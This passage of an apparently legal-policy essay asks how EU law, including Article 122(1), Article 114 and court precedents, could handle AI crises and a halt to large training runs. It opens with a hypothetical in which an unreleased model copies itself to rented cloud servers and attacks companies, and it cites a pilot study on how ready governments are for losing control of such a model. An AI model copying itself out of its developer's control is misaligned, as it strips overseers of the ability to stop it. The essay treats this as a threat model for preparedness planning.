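The model could also escape before the legal questions were settled. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers, and ask which agency would be responsible and what powers it would need to stop the model. They tentatively find that governments are less prepared for a loss of control than for AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological attacks. In some of their loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated were indispensable, so lacking any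 one of them could ruin the response. This pilot study covers only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers assigned most of the ratings themselves, but its question about who could stop a model on rented servers is a good one for the EU. If the copy ran on servers in several member states, the AI Office could give orders to the developer, who might no longer control the model, but not to the companies that owned the servers.

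After the evaluators' warning, the Commission could draft an Article 122(1) regulation addressed to cloud companies, have it translated and discuss it with governments in confidence. It would need no special legal basis to prepare the text. If the model escaped and started to disrupt companies, the Council could add the economic evidence and vote within a day or two.

### The training halt

An indefinite halt to large training runs would fail almost every condition of Article 122(1), because the economy faces no present difficulty and the halt would not be temporary. The freeze on Russian assets was also open-ended, but it was based on documented losses.

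The AI Act would not help either, because it lets developers exceed its computing threshold if they carry out extra duties. The campaign group PauseAI rightly argues that the Act was not designed for the risks the group sees in a race to build superintelligence (PauseAI, in *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*).

The Council might lawfully stop some training temporarily in two situations. In the first, a particular training run is itself causing economic damage, for example because the model has escaped and is attacking companies. An order to pause that run would be similar to the regulation for the payment attacks. In the second, Europe is short of electricity. The energy regulations of 2022 suggest that the Council could then limit the power used by large data centres, which would slow training as a side effect. But if the Council used a minor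 electricity shortage as an excuse to stop AI development, a court would probably identify the real aim from the measure's content.

Parliament and the Council would have to use Article 114 to impose a general halt. The Court has accepted strict prohibitions under that article. In *Swedish Match* (2004), it upheld an EU ban on the sale of most tobacco for oral use, partly because member states had begun to adopt different rules. A ban on selling models trained above the threshold could rest on similar reasoning if some states had started to restrict such models.

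A ban on the training itself is harder to justify, since a developer might train a model in the EU without ever selling it there. In *British American Tobacco* (2002), the Court let the EU apply its tar limits to cigarettes made in Europe for export, because some of them might re-enter the European market illegally. Lawmakers could likewise argue that a sales ban on large models would not work if developers could still train them in the EU, since the weights might leak or the models might escape. This argument is fairly good for models that could do serious harm, but much weaker for a threshold that also covered harmless ones.

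Authorities would also have to detect the training runs. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Authorities could notice its heavy electricity use, but that would not show them whether the chips were training one large model or serving customers. A developer could also divide the work between several data centres. The law would need inspections and reporting duties, which would take months to set up.

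Most of the largest training runs take place outside the EU, so an EU halt alone would have a limited effect on the risk. If the EU threatened to exclude models trained elsewhere, the member states most worried about falling behind would resist. An agreement with the United States and China would be more effective. Under Article 218 TFEU, Parliament must consent to an international agreement in a field where the EU uses the ordinary legislative procedure, so the Council could not avoid a vote in Parliament by turning the halt into a treaty.
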